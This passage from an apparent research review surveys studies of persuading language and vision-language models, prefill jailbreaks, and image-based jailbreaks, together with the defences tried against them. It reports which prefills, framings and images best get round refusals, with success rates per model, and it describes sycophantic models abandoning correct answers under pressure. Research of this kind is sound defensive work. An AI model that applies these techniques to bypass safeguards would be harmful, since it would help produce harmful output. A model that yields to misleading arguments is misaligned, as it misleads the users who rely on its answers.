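Because a model writes the arguments, results could depend on that model as well as on the target. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) tested two writer models, using a different list of 23 techniques. Persuasive rewording lowered a fact-checking system's accuracy from 89.4% to 72.6% when Qwen2.5-7B did the rewording, and to 72.7% when Llama-3-8B did. Both writers are small, so a much stronger one might lower accuracy further.

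### Arguments against what the image shows

None of these jailbreak tests included images. The persuasion test of MMAligner did, but it seems to have used only 13 prompts. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on vision-language models. They tested whether a user could talk a model out of a correct answer about a photograph, a simpler outcome than refusal.

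The experiments used 920 multiple-choice questions, selected from 2,000 because all 11 models answered them correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote arguments for a wrong answer in four styles. In one example, the highest bird in a photograph is flying, but the user says it is sitting. In the repetition version, the user simply insists on this. In the logical version, the user misreads visual details, such as the bird's wings and posture. The user poses as an expert in image processing in the credibility version and describes a calm, restful scene in the emotional version.

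The table shows accuracy after one message. Every model started at 100%.

| Model | Repetition | Logic | Credibility | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 59.1% | 73.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.6% | 45.4% | 58.7% | 79.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 75.0% | 43.4% | 54.8% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
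| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| average of all 11 | 50.9% | 43.5% | 51.3% | 61.5% |

Logical arguments were the most effective overall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repetition mainly sways proprietary models, but this is true only of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash was far more vulnerable to logic, and GPT-4o-mini gave in to almost everything. One possible explanation is that a model with good vision can check a false claim about a bird's wings against the image, but may treat repetition as an instruction to obey.

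Later messages had less effect than the first. After four rounds, average accuracy was 79.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 12.0% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers stopped arguing about a question once the model changed its answer, so it could not change back. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have helped some of them detect that the arguments conflicted with the image.

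Adding a system prompt that told the four proprietary models to check their answers against the image raised average accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points. However, every user message in this test was wrong, so a model that ignored users completely would have scored 100%. In real use, such a model would also ignore users who noticed something it had missed.

### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

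In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion towards both right and wrong answers on text-only questions. Their framework, DuET-PD, uses 1,300 multiple-choice knowledge questions and 946 safety questions, each with one safe answer. The user argues for a wrong answer if the model's first answer is right, and for the right answer if it is wrong. The arguments use six of Zeng and colleagues' techniques, plus simple repetition, and each conversation has three persuasive turns.

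On safety questions, misleading arguments made Llama-3.1-8B abandon 94% of its correct answers, while good arguments corrected only 72% of its wrong ones. GPT-4o usually kept its answers in both cases, abandoning only 12% of its correct ones but accepting only 26% of valid corrections.

Tan and colleagues then used half the questions to train Llama-3.1-8B with DPO in two ways. Resistance-only training rewarded answering correctly at first and rejecting misleading arguments. Balanced training, which they call Holistic DPO, also rewarded accepting valid corrections. The table gives results on the other half of the questions after three turns of persuasion.

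| Questions | Training | Correct at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Correct after misleading turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | none added | 72.03% | 94.16% | 71.65% | 4.21% |
| Safety | resistance only | 90.04% | 0.67% | 1.22% | 89.44% |
| Safety | balanced | 88.98% | 13.98% | 70.33% | 76.54% |
| Knowledge | none added | 37.38% | 96.65% | 98.74% | 1.25% |
| Knowledge | resistance only | 36.46% | 6.57% | 14.35% | 34.07% |
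| Knowledge | balanced | 37.54% | 73.54% | 89.44% | 9.93% |

The resistance-only model looks best when tested only on misleading arguments, but it almost never changed its answer in response to any argument. When it first chose an unsafe option on a safety question, users' arguments got it to abandon that choice only 1.22% of the time. A durable model needs to resist misleading arguments and also correct its mistakes when users give it valid arguments.

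The last column combines two improvements. If $A_0$ is the share of answers that were correct at first and $F$ is the share of those that the model abandons, accuracy after misleading persuasion is

$$A_3=A_0(1-F).$$

For the balanced model on safety questions, this is $0.8898\times(1-0.1398)\approx0.765$. If the training had reduced $F$ without raising $A_0$ from 72%, the result would have been about 62%. So better first answers account for roughly 15 points of the gain.

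The tuned models also made few mistakes on the safety questions, so each model's correction rate is based on only about 50 questions. The test arguments were produced by the same process as the training arguments, which probably made them easier to resist than a new kind of argument from a real user.

Balanced training worked much less well on knowledge questions, where the model still abandoned 74% of its correct answers. This may be because the safe option is often recognisable from its wording, whereas a model that lacks the relevant chemistry knowledge, for example, has little basis for telling a good correction from a bad one.

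The effects of different arguments were almost the reverse of those in the image test. Here, repetition was the most effective technique on open-weight models, flipping 76% of their correct answers. It was the least effective on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, at 32%, compared with 41% for arguments that cited evidence. The two studies worded repetition differently, with Zhang and colleagues calling the wrong answer undeniable and Tan and colleagues just stating it. A ranking of persuasion techniques from one test may therefore not hold in another.

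### Where sycophancy comes from in training

In DuET-PD, misleading arguments changed the answers of newer open-weight models more often than those of their predecessors. They flipped 75% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct safety answers, compared with 44% of Qwen2-7B's. Tan and colleagues suggest that preference tuning might be responsible. It is a common explanation for sycophancy, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences rewards agreement.

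Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested that explanation on three small text models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They used three sycophancy tests, in which higher scores mean more sycophancy. In the factual test, a user disputes correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, starting with a simple challenge and escalating to one with a citation. In the opinion test, a user describes their beliefs and asks which side the model supports. The social test measures habits such as validating the user and accepting a doubtful premise.

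| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Factual | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Factual | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
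| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference tuning raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference tuning. The pretrained models were the most sycophantic on the factual test, which is the closest to persuasion. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test came after preference tuning, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

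These results are good evidence that preference tuning isn't the main source of sycophancy in these three models, but it may still contribute. Yang and colleagues used the models' internal activity to estimate how sycophantic the training data was. For all three models, the preferred answers scored as more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, so the pairs encouraged sycophancy at least somewhat.

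Preference tuning could also have had an indirect effect, because other companies' preference-tuned models wrote much of the data for supervised tuning. Yang and colleagues can't rule out that sycophancy entered the data this way. They tested no vision-language models and no models with more than 8 billion parameters.

DuET-PD shows that DPO can also greatly reduce yielding to persuasion when the preference pairs reward resistance. So whether preference tuning makes a model more or less sycophantic depends heavily on which answers the pairs reward.

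### What preference pairs can teach about sources

Choosing the right mix of "resist" and "update" pairs may not be enough. Yang and Yeung (2026) argue in *Resist, Update, Reject* that such pairs usually lack the information a model needs to decide whom to believe. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model, on an artificial task. The model sees clues and picks one of two answers, and then a source claims the other is right. A good model should resist bare pressure, update when the source is reliable, and reject the claim when the source is no more accurate than chance.

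In ordinary resist-and-update training, whether the model should change its answer depends on whether the message contains testimony, regardless of how reliable the source is. Yang and Yeung varied the weight $w$ given to the update pairs in DPO. At $w=0$, the model never updated on a reliable source and rejected the worthless one 85% of the time. At $w=2$, it updated on the reliable source 97% of the time but never rejected the worthless one. No setting did well on both. Before this training, the model updated on the reliable source 67% of the time and rejected the worthless one 52% of the time, so it could partly tell them apart. Training on a single trade-off removed that ability.

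Their remedy was to include reliability in the training examples. Suppose the clues make the model's first answer correct with probability $p$, and an independent source that is right with probability $r$ disagrees. The log-odds that the first answer is right are then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

This is negative exactly when $r>p$, so the model should change its answer only when the source is more reliable than the model's own evidence. For example, if a source that is right 75% of the time disagrees with the model, an answer held with 70% confidence drops to about 44% and should be changed, while one held with 80% confidence drops to about 57% and should be kept.

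DPO on examples that covered many combinations of $r$ and $p$ taught the model an approximate version of this rule. It made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64% before training, and it required a more reliable source when its own evidence was stronger. Supervised fine-tuning on the same correct answers reached only 50%. Unlike that data, the preference pairs also include wrong decisions, and this contrast seems to have mattered.

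A serious weakness of the trained model was that it relied on sources' claims about their own reliability. When an independent audit contradicted such a claim, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. A manipulative user could exploit this by claiming to be reliable. Real conversations also rarely include a number for how trustworthy someone is, and it is unknown whether this training would work with less explicit signs.

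### Moral arguments

Moral questions make this harder because it is often unclear which arguments should change a model's mind. *Consistency Is Not Validity* used self-rewarded training on text alone to teach a small Gemma 4 model to argue well, in the hope that its judgement would improve too. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to check that no action in any of them could satisfy both duties. The model wrote eight arguments per prompt and compared them in pairs to decide which ones earned a reward.

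The model became much more decisive. It used words like "must" and "should" far more often, and the share of indirect answers to people asking for advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. On ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But it also accepted the user's framing more often and became less accurate at identifying the morals of fables, where its score fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

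The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will build on the easiest premise to find, usually the one in the user's message. A test without training fits this explanation. Giving the original model four example answers made its verdicts even more stable, with only 2.1% changing when the options were swapped, but raised the rate at which it accepted the user's framing from 5.2% to 29.0%. A persuasive user could therefore get a firmer answer from such a model by describing the situation misleadingly.

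Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, examined what makes a model revise a moral judgement. They gave eight models 78 written dilemmas and asked them to answer on a seven-point scale between two options. The dilemmas have no agreed answer, so a change of position isn't necessarily a mistake.

Models moved further towards views that were close to their own. They typically closed 30–50% of the gap when an argument supported a position one or two points away, but only 7–24% when the position was four or more points away. Differences in the arguments' persuasiveness explained little of this pattern. A user who wants a large change might therefore do better with several small steps, although Wang and Koch did not test this.

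They also put each of seven models into a discussion with three copies of itself. Two of the less capable models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence steadily as more copies disagreed. The other five models held their position when one copy supported them and two opposed them, and three of these five lost confidence only when all three copies opposed them. It is hard to know how much of the difference comes from ability, because the weaker group had only two models and most of the stronger models were also newer.

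Older models' choices depended heavily on who was said to hold a view. Wang and Koch told models that they had earlier chosen a position they had not actually preferred. GPT-4o then favoured the planted position over its real one 91% of the time, compared with 44% when they attributed the same position to the user and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. Newer models were less susceptible, and GPT-5.4 adopted the position falsely recorded as its own only 12% of the time.

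This may be less persuasion than acceptance of the conversation's account of what happened. Even so, when the researchers followed up with an argument for the model's original view, seven of the models each kept between 26% and 47% of the planted positions they had adopted, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%.

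## Experiments with prefilled responses

A prefill works much like the false records that Wang and Koch gave models, but within a single answer. It needs no argument, so it tests whether a model can still refuse after its answer has started to comply. Nearly all experiments with prefills used text-only models.

### Where tuning changes a model

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for the points in an answer where safety tuning makes a difference. They compared two tuned text-only models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with the pretrained versions of the same models. A jailbroken copy of GPT-3.5 supplied harmful answers to 330 requests. The researchers fed these answers to the tuned and pretrained models token by token, and at each position $k$ they measured how far apart the predictions for the next token were:

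$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer so far, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose the tuned model starts its answer with a refusal word 97% of the time and the pretrained model does so 10% of the time. If we treat all other words as one alternative, the divergence is about 2.1. If both models give a refusal word a 2% probability ten tokens into a harmful answer, the divergence is 0.

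For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, each tuned model predicted the next word much as its pretrained version did. This is the main observation behind the idea of shallow alignment.

Qi and colleagues also tried the reverse of an attack, prefilling the pretrained models' responses with the opening words of a refusal. Depending on the wording, the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama 2, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. These models had already learned during pretraining how a refusal usually continues, so safety tuning could get most of its effect just by making a few opening words more likely. The tuned models did begin with a stock refusal more than 96% of the time.

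Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse after the start of a response. People who write example answers don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't penalized for what it would have written next. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead gives a mathematical explanation, tracing the pattern to how training signals concentrate on early tokens.

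### Recovery examples

If models can't recover from a harmful start because they never practise it, training on such starts should help. Qi and colleagues built recovery examples from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model receives the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and training raises the probability that it continues with the refusal:

$$\min_\theta\ 0.2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\bigr]+0.8\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\bigr]$$

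$k$ is 0 in half the cases, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and a random number from 1 to 100 in the rest. The second term trains the model on harmless instructions $x'$ with its own original answers $y'$, so that it stays able to help.

Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The table shows how often prefills succeeded before and after this training.

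| Harmful tokens prefilled | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The first five prefilled tokens caused most of the increase in the original model's harmful responses. The training nearly removed this weakness at all four prefill lengths, and the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. On the same requests, the training also cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of tokens to the request, by about half, from 36.5% to 18.4%.

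However, the longest test prefill was 40 tokens, well within the 100 tokens covered in training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to recover from the kind of prefill it was trained on, but not that it has learned to stop whenever its answer becomes harmful.

### Current open-weight models

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models from six providers, in the largest study of prefills so far. Among the six recent large models they covered in most detail, the best single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% of harmful requests with GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% with DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. When an attacker could try all 23 kinds, success was close to 100% for nearly every model. Most Llama 3 and Llama 4 models often answered harmful requests even without a prefill if the researchers asked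 enough times, and prefills often raised the success rate above 90%.

Llama 4 is the only one of these model families designed to accept images, but the study gave it only text requests, like the others. The study therefore provides no evidence on how an image changes the effect of a prefill.

The Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, which writes out its reasoning before answering, held up best. No single kind of general-purpose prefill worked on more than about a third of requests, although trying all of them succeeded on 75%. GPT-OSS-120B was more robust when the prefill came at the start of its reasoning, where trying every kind succeeded on only 25% of requests. But when the researchers bypassed the reasoning stage, the figure rose to at least 99%.

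Prefills designed for a particular model also weakened this robustness. One such prefill succeeded on 92% of requests with GPT-OSS-120B. Another raised the success rate on Qwen3-Next Thinking from about 32% to 55%, and cutting the model's reasoning short after the prefill raised it to 84%. Struppek and colleagues did little to refine these attacks, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

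In several other reasoning models, nearly all the harmful material appeared in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks. That makes sense for open-weight models, because anyone running one can read its reasoning, but the same output would be less dangerous in a service that showed only the refusal.

Within most model families, attack success rates were similar at every size, though among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models the larger ones were more vulnerable. The choice of prefill mattered far more than model size. Averaged over the six main models, a generic expression of agreement worked on 20% of requests, while the most effective kind of prefill worked on 74%. Testing just one simple prefill can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

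A successful prefill can still produce a worse answer than the model could otherwise give. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96% of problems on a mathematics test, but most prefills that skipped its reasoning lowered its score by 10 to 54 percentage points. Most prefills lowered Qwen3-Next's score only slightly or not at all. Struppek and colleagues expect prefills to work on technically difficult harmful requests too, but the requests they tested mostly needed general information and little reasoning.

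*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) also found that prefills raised attack success against text models 3.4-fold on average. Prefills generally worked better than adding attack text to the end of the user's prompt. This suggests that the position of the text matters as well as its content, so an attacker benefits from being able to write the start of the answer. Some commercial services have allowed this, under rules that vary by provider.

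### DPO under prefill attacks

The most relevant comparison for preference tuning is in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained two text-only models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with several losses and then prefilled their answers to harmful requests.

The paper's own method, DOOR, adds a supervised training loss on recovery examples to the unlearning loss NPO. A second version, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the words that matter most for turning an answer into a refusal. The last three columns below are for Llama-3-8B. "Dialogue attacks" are conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several messages.

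| Training | Prefills, Gemma-2-2B | Prefills, Llama-3-8B | Dialogue attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none added | 34.6% | 54.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 6.0% | 21.0% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| supervised, with recovery examples | 1.0% | 7.1% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DOOR | 0.9% | 5.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 3.4% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

DPO helped considerably, but prefills still succeeded about three times as often on Llama-3-8B as they did after supervised training with recovery examples. Zhao and colleagues explain this by looking at how hard DPO pushes the model at each training step. In the notation used earlier for DPO, every update is multiplied by

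$$w=\sigma\bigl(\beta\,\Delta(y_l)-\beta\,\Delta(y_w)\bigr),$$

where $y_w$ is the refusal and $y_l$ is the harmful answer. At the start of training $w$ is 0.5, and it shrinks as the gap between the two answers grows. The gap can grow just because the harmful answer has become less likely. With $\beta=0.5$, the value used in these experiments, a drop of 10 in the harmful answer's log-probability brings $w$ below 0.01 even if the refusal is no more likely than before. For an answer of several hundred tokens, that is a small drop per token. DPO then almost stops training on the pair, whereas supervised training continues to raise the probability of the refusal itself.

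The trained models behaved as this explanation predicts. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave refusal wording an even lower probability than the original model did. DPO also changed the model's predictions mainly in the first few tokens of the answer, while supervised training with recovery examples changed them more evenly throughout.

The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, because the supervised run used recovery examples and the results table doesn't show whether the DPO run did. Zhao and colleagues report elsewhere that adding such examples also made DPO more resistant to prefills, so developers can reduce the problem and still use preference tuning. DPO also protected LLaVA better than supervised tuning did against Weng and colleagues' image attacks, so it is not always the weaker method.

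None of the methods did much against dialogue attacks. Even W-DOOR, which nearly eliminated successful prefills, lowered the success rate of these attacks on Llama-3-8B by only about 7 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the training data lacked long conversations. A model that recovers well from a prefill may still give a harmful answer when a user gradually leads it towards one.

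### Prefills of hundreds or thousands of tokens

A model trained on harmful openings of up to 100 tokens might still fail later in the answer. To test this, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They then used up to the first 2,500 tokens of these answers as prefills for other models. All the requests were text.

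On one set of harmful requests, a 25-token prefill lowered the refusal rate of the original open-weight models from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, a proprietary model from 2025, did better but still refused less than a quarter of the time after a 100-token prefill. Recovery examples helped Gemma-2-9B, but the protection weakened as the prefill grew longer, and after 500 tokens the model refused only about half the time.

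Zhang and colleagues' own remedy uses the special marker that chat software places between the user's message and the model's answer. In ordinary safety training, refusals come right after this marker. Inserting it again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse, as though it were responding to the harmful text for the first time.

A provider could use this to check answers as the model writes them. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the conversation, inserts the marker into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and lets the original answer continue. A second version skips the extra writing and uses a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the model's activations at the marker.

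The table gives refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B after a 500-token harmful prefill. Each range covers four sets of requests.

| Defence | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| none added | 0–1% |
| recovery examples | 47–61% |
| asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95–99% |
| inserting the marker and letting the model continue | 79–94% |
| inserting the marker and reading the activations | 99.7–100% |

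The probe stayed close to 100% on the open-weight models even after 2,500 tokens. It wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which are written to look dangerous. After a 500-token prefill, inserting the marker and letting the model continue brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95%. So these models' activations still contained information about harmfulness when their ordinary output no longer reflected it.

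For the original and recovery-trained models, the researchers searched the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases. A model that changed course later, or without using one of these phrases, would count as a failure, so the test may understate how safely these models behaved. A long prefill is also an unusual attack, because the attacker must already have hundreds of tokens of harmful text. The test is probably more relevant to what happens after a different jailbreak has made the model start writing harmful text.

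Recovery training was also easy to undo. Fifty steps of further training on harmless instructions cut the recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. The probe still caught more than 99% of cases after 1,000 such steps. But the probe works only while the software runs it, so Any-Depth Alignment is much more useful to a provider than to a developer who releases model weights.

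### Training several ways to refuse

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) try to train models whose refusals are harder to disable. They reason that many jailbreaks weaken the same direction in a model's activations, and that removing this direction can be enough to stop the model from refusing. They train a text-only model to refuse with that direction removed, find the new direction it relies on, and repeat the process with both removed.

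After $k$ rounds, the directions found so far span a small subspace. Let the columns of $Q_k$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. During the next round of training on harmful requests, the method replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h-Q_kQ_k^\top h,$$

which removes everything that lies along the earlier directions. To lower its loss, the model has to find another way to refuse. A second loss keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones. Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds on each of five models and kept the version that did best on a separate set of attacks. They remove the directions only during training, so the finished model could use any of them.

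The method was designed for jailbreaks in the user's message, where it lowered average attack success to 1.6%. It was also tested against prefills containing the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable answer. Their average success fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but results varied widely between models. After training, prefills succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but still succeeded between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B.

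Llama-3-8B was also the model that the method protected best against ordinary jailbreaks, with an average attack success rate of 0.5%. A developer who tested only attacks in the user's message would have thought it the safest of the five models. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need explicit training against prefills.

Training on recovery examples, which targets one way of starting a harmful answer, doesn't reliably protect against others. Coalson and Hong tested it as a rival defence against ordinary jailbreaks and found that it lowered the average attack success rate from 14.2% to 2.2% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 47.5% to 39.6% on Gemma-2-9B.

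### Deciding before answering

Other researchers try to use the large influence that the start of an answer has on the rest. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) train a text-only model to write a short assessment of what the user wants, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. The safety decision therefore comes after some analysis instead of in the first few words.

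Reinforcement learning trains the model to make the right decision at the end of a conversation. In one version, the researchers know in advance whether each training conversation is harmful, so a simple rule can check the decision. In the other, a judge model scores the reply, and the model being trained can also redirect the user to something safe.

Ma and colleagues tested the method mainly on harmful requests spread over several messages, the kind of attack that Zhao and colleagues' training hardly affected. Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of safe replies rose from 60% to 90% with the rule and 93% with the judge. But the share of harmless requests refused on XSTest also rose, from 10% to between 20% and 22%.

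The researchers then replaced the model's decision with one of their own. When they forced a decision to refuse, even the model without this training always gave a safe reply. When they forced a decision to comply, that model's safety collapsed, but the trained models remained much safer. Training had therefore improved the reply as well as the decision before it.

In their hardest test, Ma and colleagues forced the model to decide to refuse, then prefilled its reply with the start of a harmful answer. Without the training, a few prefilled tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama model lost its protection more gradually, but with longer prefills the trained Qwen3-8B did little better than its untrained version. The researchers designed the method for attackers who control only the user's messages and exclude anyone who can write in the model's answer. The method could suit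 a provider that blocks prefills, but it doesn't solve the problem for open-weight models.

### Evidence from vision-language models

The most direct evidence on vision-language models comes from *SafetyReminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2026), which examined where safety-related words, such as those in refusals and warnings, appeared in LLaVA-1.5-7B's and Qwen2-VL-7B's answers to harmful requests. These words were common at the beginning and end of the answers but largely absent in between. Prefilling the answers shifted these words towards the end.

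In one published example, a model gives instructions for breaking into someone's computer and only then warns that doing so without consent is illegal and unethical. Tang and colleagues call this delayed safety awareness.

The pattern fits shallow alignment, but it is little evidence of how often a prefill succeeds. The researchers plotted where safety-related words occurred, which doesn't show how many answers contained any, and they reported no attack success rate for prefills. A warning at the end could also be a habit learned from training text, where dangerous instructions often come with a disclaimer.

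Activations provide somewhat better evidence that the models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Tang and colleagues used pairs of prompts with similar wording but different images, so the image helped determine whether a request was harmful. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts were easy to tell apart at the start of an answer and harder in the middle. They separated again when the researchers inserted a short learned prompt into the answer. This resembles the effect of inserting the marker in text-only models.

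The learned prompt is also the basis of a defence. It consists of four vectors that stand in for words, and training changes only these vectors. The harmful training examples are essentially recovery examples with images: the model receives an image, a request and part of a harmful answer, and the prompt is trained to make it refuse. When the model is in use, the software tries the prompt after every 16 tokens and keeps it in the answer only if a classifier detects likely harm.

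Across six safety tests, average attack success fell from 76.1% to 5.0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 50.0% to 4.7% on Qwen2-VL. The tests included harmful requests written in images and images altered to cause harmful answers. On a test of ordinary questions about images, refusals rose slightly, from 2.3% to 3.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 3.7% to 4.1% for Qwen2-VL. None of the six safety tests used a prefill attack, even though the prompt was trained in a way that closely resembled one.

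Tang and colleagues also tried training the prompt only to make harmful and harmless activations easier to tell apart. LLaVA-1.5's average attack success on four of the tests fell only from 78.4% to 74.7%. When the training also taught the model to write a refusal, average attack success fell to 6.2%. A model can therefore clearly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally and still answer the harmful ones.

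Other evidence on vision-language models is even less direct. Liu and colleagues, for example, used prefills to flip moral verdicts. This evidence does not show how prefills of different lengths affect harmful answers before and after preference tuning. Qi and colleagues made that comparison for supervised recovery training, but on a text-only model.

Still, many vision-language models probably have the same weakness. Many are built on an existing text model, as LLaVA-1.5 is on Vicuna and Qwen2-VL is on Qwen2. Preference datasets such as SPA-VL also pair complete answers and don't deliberately include ones that begin harmfully and then recover. Unless a developer adds such examples, training on these pairs gives the model little practice at stopping a harmful answer partway through.

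The success rates are much less likely to carry over to vision-language models. Even among Coalson and Hong's text-only models, the same training left some resistant to prefills and another highly vulnerable. Adding an image encoder and training on pictures could raise or lower the rates. A useful experiment would be to prefill the same vision-language model before and after DPO, with and without recovery examples, and repeat each test with a harmful image, a harmless image and no image.

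## Experiments that vary the image

An attack on a vision-language model often changes several things at once. It might turn the request into a story, write part of it on a picture and add an official-looking document. If the attack works on 60% of requests, a developer can't tell from that figure alone which change made it work. Researchers can find out by keeping the request the same and changing one factor at a time.

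### Framing, image and delivery

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in *MMJailBench*. They combined 272 harmful requests with six framings, five kinds of image and two ways of delivering the instruction, for a total of 16,320 tests per model. The instruction was either typed as text or written in the image. The framings are fixed templates, such as a story or an academic analysis. The images show a danger, a work scene, a person in a professional role, an identity card or an authorisation document. GPT-5 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and an attack succeeded if the answer scored at least 4, meaning it gave usable help.

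Average attack success ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. The table shows how much each factor mattered, using 16-model averages calculated from the published results.

| Factor | Lowest attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 23% (playing a system with its own rules) | 64% (story) |
| Kind of harm | 27% (sexual content) | 57% (cyber abuse) |
| Delivery | 41% (writing in the image) | 51% (typed text) |
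| Kind of image | 44% (professional role) | 47% (authorisation document) |

Framing made the biggest difference. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave harmful help in 91% of tests with the academic framing and in fewer than 1% with the system framing, so a benchmark that used only the system framing would have made it look almost perfectly safe. Across harm categories, the rate of harmful help for economic harm was 56%, nearly as high as for cyber abuse, followed by privacy violations and deception at 52% each.

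Wang and colleagues also compared these images with controls. Attacks succeeded 34.8% of the time without an image, 35.5% with a nature photograph and between 43.2% and 47.7% with the five relevant kinds of image. They conclude that signs of authority are especially effective, because authorisation documents had the highest rate. The main results only weakly support this. Authorisation documents averaged just 1.4 points more than pictures of danger in those results, and Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful help less often with a document than with any other kind of image. Relevant pictures seem to help an attack, but it is much less clear that they need to look official.

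Writing the instruction in the image made attacks less successful on average. Some of these failures happened because the model misread the image, so Wang and colleagues also calculated a conditional rate that leaves out misunderstood inputs:

$$\text{CASR}=\frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N-N_{\text{mismatch}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tests and $N_{\text{mismatch}}$ is the number in which the model misunderstood the input. Models misunderstood 4.1% of instructions in images and 0.4% of typed ones. With those cases excluded, attacks succeeded 42.3% of the time with images and 50.9% with typed text, so misreading explains less than 2 points of the 10-point gap. In the tests of moral judgement, invented backgrounds also had less effect in the picture than in the prompt.

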